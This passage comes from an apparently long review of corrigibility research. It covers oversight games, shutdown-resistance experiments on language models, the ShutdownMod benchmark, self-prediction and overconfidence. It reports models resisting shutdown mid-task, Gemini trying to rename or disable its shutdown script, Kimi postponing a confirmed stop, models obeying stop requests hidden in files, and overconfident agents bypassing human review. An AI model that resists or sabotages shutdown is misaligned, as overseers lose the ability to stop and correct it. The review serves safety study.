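In their experiments, the shared reward subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and a small amount each time the agent asks or the human oversees. For this reward, the second theorem shows that if the two players can avoid unsafe actions entirely, one way of doing so needs the least oversight, and under it neither player alone can reduce the deductions for asking and overseeing without risking an unsafe action. The third theorem limits the loss of performance to ε/(1 − γ) if no single correction loses more than ε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10.

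Safe cooperation is not the only stable outcome, however. If the agent never asks, oversight takes effort and changes nothing, so the human does best to trust. If the human always trusts, the agent gains nothing by asking. Once they settle into this pattern, neither has a reason to change alone, however dangerous the agent's policy is. The second theorem shows that a better outcome exists, but not that they will learn to reach it.

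Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a grid with three patches of lava on the agent's path. The agent's policy was trained without lava. An unsafe step carries a penalty of 50, while asking and overseeing carry penalties of 0.1 each. If both players act together, the combined penalty is 0.2, so asking is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. An agent that estimates the risk at 0.1% will not ask, even if the real risk is 100%. The human in this test knows only which moves avoid immediate danger and picks one of them at random.

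At the start of training, about 15% of runs included an unsafe step. This fell to zero within 2,500 rounds, while the players' rate of intervention fell from about half the time to 28%. The agent thus learned when to ask by entering the lava, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when a single unsafe step does permanent damage. It also keeps asking, because the underlying policy never learns to avoid the lava.

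In a second experiment, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human. The tasks involved tools such as email, payment services and smart locks, and some steps were risky because the user's instructions were incomplete. After training on 114 scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones in 30 new scenarios. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

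The agent could therefore recognise risky steps in scenarios it hadn't seen. But the researchers had built all the scenarios in the same way and decided which steps were risky, so the agent learned from the penalties what kinds of risk to look for. Real users are also less predictable than a model trained alongside the agent. If they rarely look at its questions, the agent can learn that asking isn't worthwhile. The human can't intervene when the agent acts without asking, so a stop command would then have no effect.

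## What tests on language models show

Unlike the expected-utility agents in the theorems, language models have no explicit utility function or table of probabilities, and rewording their instructions can change what they do. Tests on them can't confirm or refute a theorem, but they can show whether real systems make the forecasts that the theorems assume.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

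In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the model ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

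An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction added that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs. When it gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2%. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), most models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally outrank the user's.

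Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect problems until it received the message "Done" and then submit all its answers. On its third request, it learned that requesting another problem would shut it down, so if it complied, it would never submit anything. They counted the model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately, a stricter standard than Schlatter and colleagues used, and ran each version 1,000 times.

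| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the way to comply is to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the notice arriving only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

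In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. At 95% confidence, perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and perfect compliance in 500 runs with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

### Misreading the situation or preferring to continue

A model may resist shutdown because it misunderstands what people want or what its actions will do. Or it may understand both and still prefer to finish its task. Thornley's first theorem covers the second case. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct, because it is enough that it prefers the future in which the work gets done.

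The rerun contains evidence of misreading. Gemini sometimes ran no command at all because its reasoning mistakenly treated this as the way to accept the shutdown. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers used another copy of Gemini to classify the reasoning, and it found this suspicion in 33% of the failures in the first version and 89% in the second, or about 31% and 14% of all runs.

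But in the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it reasoned that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In some of these runs it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

The results with clarified instructions don't show which explanation is right, because the new wording both explained how to comply, which corrects a forecast, and made complying more important than the maths, which changes the model's priorities. The version with the late notice doesn't show this either, since a model that has submitted its answers has no unfinished work to protect and no conflicting instructions to misread. A commenter on the post argued that the model does see that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but gives explicit instructions more weight. Google DeepMind agrees that the results do not rule out a mild preference for staying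 on.

To test whether a model resists shutdown because it misread the situation or because it prioritizes finishing the task, researchers could correct its beliefs and leave its priorities alone. They could tell the model which command shuts it down, prove that the notice is genuine, and explain that the operators know they will lose the answers. A model that had misread the situation should then comply, while one that prioritizes finishing should still resist. Researchers could also leave the notice as unclear as before but guarantee that another program will submit the answers. This should reduce resistance mainly in a model that prioritizes getting the task finished.

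### Requests that the agent can verify

*ShutdownMod* carries out part of this test by letting the model check whether a request is genuine. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work and inserted a request to stop. The model could then stop, postpone, refuse, or first have the request's digital signature checked. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers working with coding agents). Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

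The models failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In an earlier round, the researchers had sent the same requests as plain text, with no signature and no named operator. They had also hidden stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

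| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

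Without a way to check the source, a model has to guess whether a stop request comes from someone entitled to send it. Qwen and Fable rarely or never obeyed a fake request hidden in their input but ignored many real ones, while Gemini did the reverse. The off-switch argument depends on this kind of prediction about people, which matters here even though the human makes no mistakes. Results improved in a later round that added a signature, but the signature may not explain the whole improvement because that round also gave the models explicit instructions about shutdown.

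Some models kept working after the check had confirmed the shutdown request. These cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, or about 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.4% of all tests. Doubt about the sender doesn't explain these cases well. In one, Kimi confirmed the request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it, which looks like a preference for finishing the work.

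Other failures look like mistakes about what the request or the options meant. In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but chose the option to postpone. When a request to stop mentioned that the token budget was nearly used up, Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the failures included a remark that the request was suspicious, and 22% included an explanation that the task came first. These are only the models' stated reasons, as classified by another model.

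The tests begin when a shutdown request arrives, so they can't detect an agent that would keep people from sending one. The researchers also blocked all task commands and recorded a decision to stop without checking that a process ended. In Carey and Everitt's terms, they measured the decision to obey, which comes before the shutdown. The network agent that cut off its own stop command could pass all of these tests.

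Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their average estimates were 0.95 and 0.98 for the benchmark transcripts and 0.79 for the SWE-chat transcripts, close to the 0.81 for real deployments. This makes it less likely that the low failure rates on SWE-chat are due to models recognising a test.

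### Predicting their own behaviour

The three-step model, Thornley's Backward Induction and the realistic self-modifying agent all use a forecast of the agent's own later choices. Early studies of whether language models can make such forecasts had mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two of them. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts predicted them better than other models trained to predict those answers. Laine and colleagues found that models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow.

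Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a larger test with controls that earlier work lacked. In nine evaluations, they measured how often twelve models (some of them the same model with and without reasoning) showed behaviors such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, lying under pressure or breaking a policy. Each evaluation covered many situations, such as different school subjects. The models then predicted their own rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless.

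| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction for AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions for themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
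| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect something about how AI systems usually behave, but little about how each model differs from the norm. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting these differences. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On average, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

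An agent like this could easily expect to restore a way to stop it later and then leave it broken. However, the theorems concern the forecasts an agent uses when it plans, which may differ from what a model reports when asked.

Training four models on records of their own behaviour made them better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but it also changed how they behaved. After one round of training, a model's predictions could match its earlier behaviour better than its new behaviour. An agent that trains its successor to predict the successor's own behaviour could run into the same problem, since the training also changes that behaviour.

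### Predicting success

In the off-switch game, an agent that overrates its own judgement will override people whose judgement is better. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of confidence on 100 difficult software repairs in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. After an agent proposed a repair, a second copy of the same model inspected the repair and estimated the chance that it was correct.

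| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Such overconfidence can lead an agent to bypass human review. Suppose a good repair is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and a human reviewer errs 30% of the time. An agent that estimates its success rate at 73% values acting alone at 4.6 and waiting for the reviewer at 4.3, so it acts alone. At the true rate of 35%, acting alone is worth −3 and waiting is worth 0.5.

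Developers can correct the average by rescaling the model's estimates against past results. For GPT, this reduced the calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't help the model tell its good repairs from its bad ones. Given one of each, GPT would rate the good one higher only about 58% of the time, and Gemini 51%, compared with 50% for random guessing. An agent with rescaled estimates might defer when it should, but it would have to ask about almost everything.

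Telling the second copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 points. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell further on bad repairs than on good ones, though the samples were too small to be sure of this. For GPT, they fell equally on both.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also examined how models act on estimates of their own chance of success. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, and they showed it the results of its earlier attempts. After nine contracts, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time. Yet given those estimates and its attitude to risk, each model chose which contracts to accept roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

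This is the closest these studies come to the agents described in the theorems. In this setting at least, the models' errors lay mainly in their beliefs, and they acted on those beliefs fairly consistently, so better reasoning about the choice would not have helped much. Several models, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned more with experience, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and earned about zero.

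More direct training may help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent's confidence on the outcomes of whole tasks can make it a reliable early warning of failure. The method needs many attempts with recorded outcomes. Software tasks supply these easily, but shutdowns are rare, and a failed stop command may go unrecorded if nobody checks whether the agent stopped.

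### Predicting side effects

The prompts for the models that Cullen and colleagues trained stated the outcome of each option, but a deployed agent has to predict the outcomes. Nayebi's penalties for side effects and the constraint that a plan must leave shutdown intact both depend on these predictions.

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested language model agents on a business software system with more than 4,000 rules and 55 automated workflows that the agents could not see. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, who then has more than three items. This triggers one workflow that lowers the employee's security clearance, and a second then takes away any equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent sees only messages that its own actions succeeded.

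Four models attempted 50 tasks each. They reached the stated goal in 22% to 38% of cases, but reached it without breaking a constraint in only 2% to 8%. When the researchers also showed them a log of every change to the database, the rate of success without a broken constraint rose to 14% to 30%. Much of the problem was therefore that the agents did not know what their actions had changed. On separate tasks, the models scored below 30% at predicting which database entries an action would change, and they usually predicted too few changes. The relay in the network example is a dependency of the same kind. Showing agents what has changed outside the part of the system they are working on may be a partial remedy.

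An agent might try to find side effects by imagining the result of each action before it acts. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in a text-based household game. At 1,590 points in the game, three models chose among four actions, one of which was impossible. Without any help, they chose correctly in 68% to 85% of cases. Seeing the true result of each action raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, while imagining the results changed it by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, described 86% of failed actions as if they had worked.

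Imagining the results did help one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which won 90% of complete games instead of 81%. Most of this gain also appeared when the model was only reminded of what it had already seen, so the exercise seems to have worked as a memory aid. An agent that must prove to itself that a plan leaves shutdown intact may therefore repeat its first mistake if it checks the plan again with the same model. Outside information helped more, and Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points when it read results imagined by Qwen.

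Forecasts are harder still when the outcome depends on other people. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. GPT-6-Sol predicted the next position exactly in 40.5% of cases when given everyone's orders, but only 7.5% when given one player's. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained on such records, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 20.8%. More training data and larger models did little to close the gap.

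The models also misjudged what difference an action would make. Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders with others that led to the same position. Without seeing the other players' orders, the two trained models predicted a different position in 52% and 60% of these cases. An agent that has to avoid changing its chance of being shut down needs to make this comparison, between what people will do if it acts and what they will do if it does not. With errors this frequent, it could avoid harmless actions and fail to avoid some that change its chance of being shut down.

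Searching through more plans did not make up for poor forecasts. Ni and colleagues had an agent choose its orders from up to ten candidates by predicting the result of each. When the predicting model had the other players' orders, the agent did nearly as well as it would have with the game's actual rules. Without those orders, adding candidates raised the agent's predicted gain but barely changed its actual gain.
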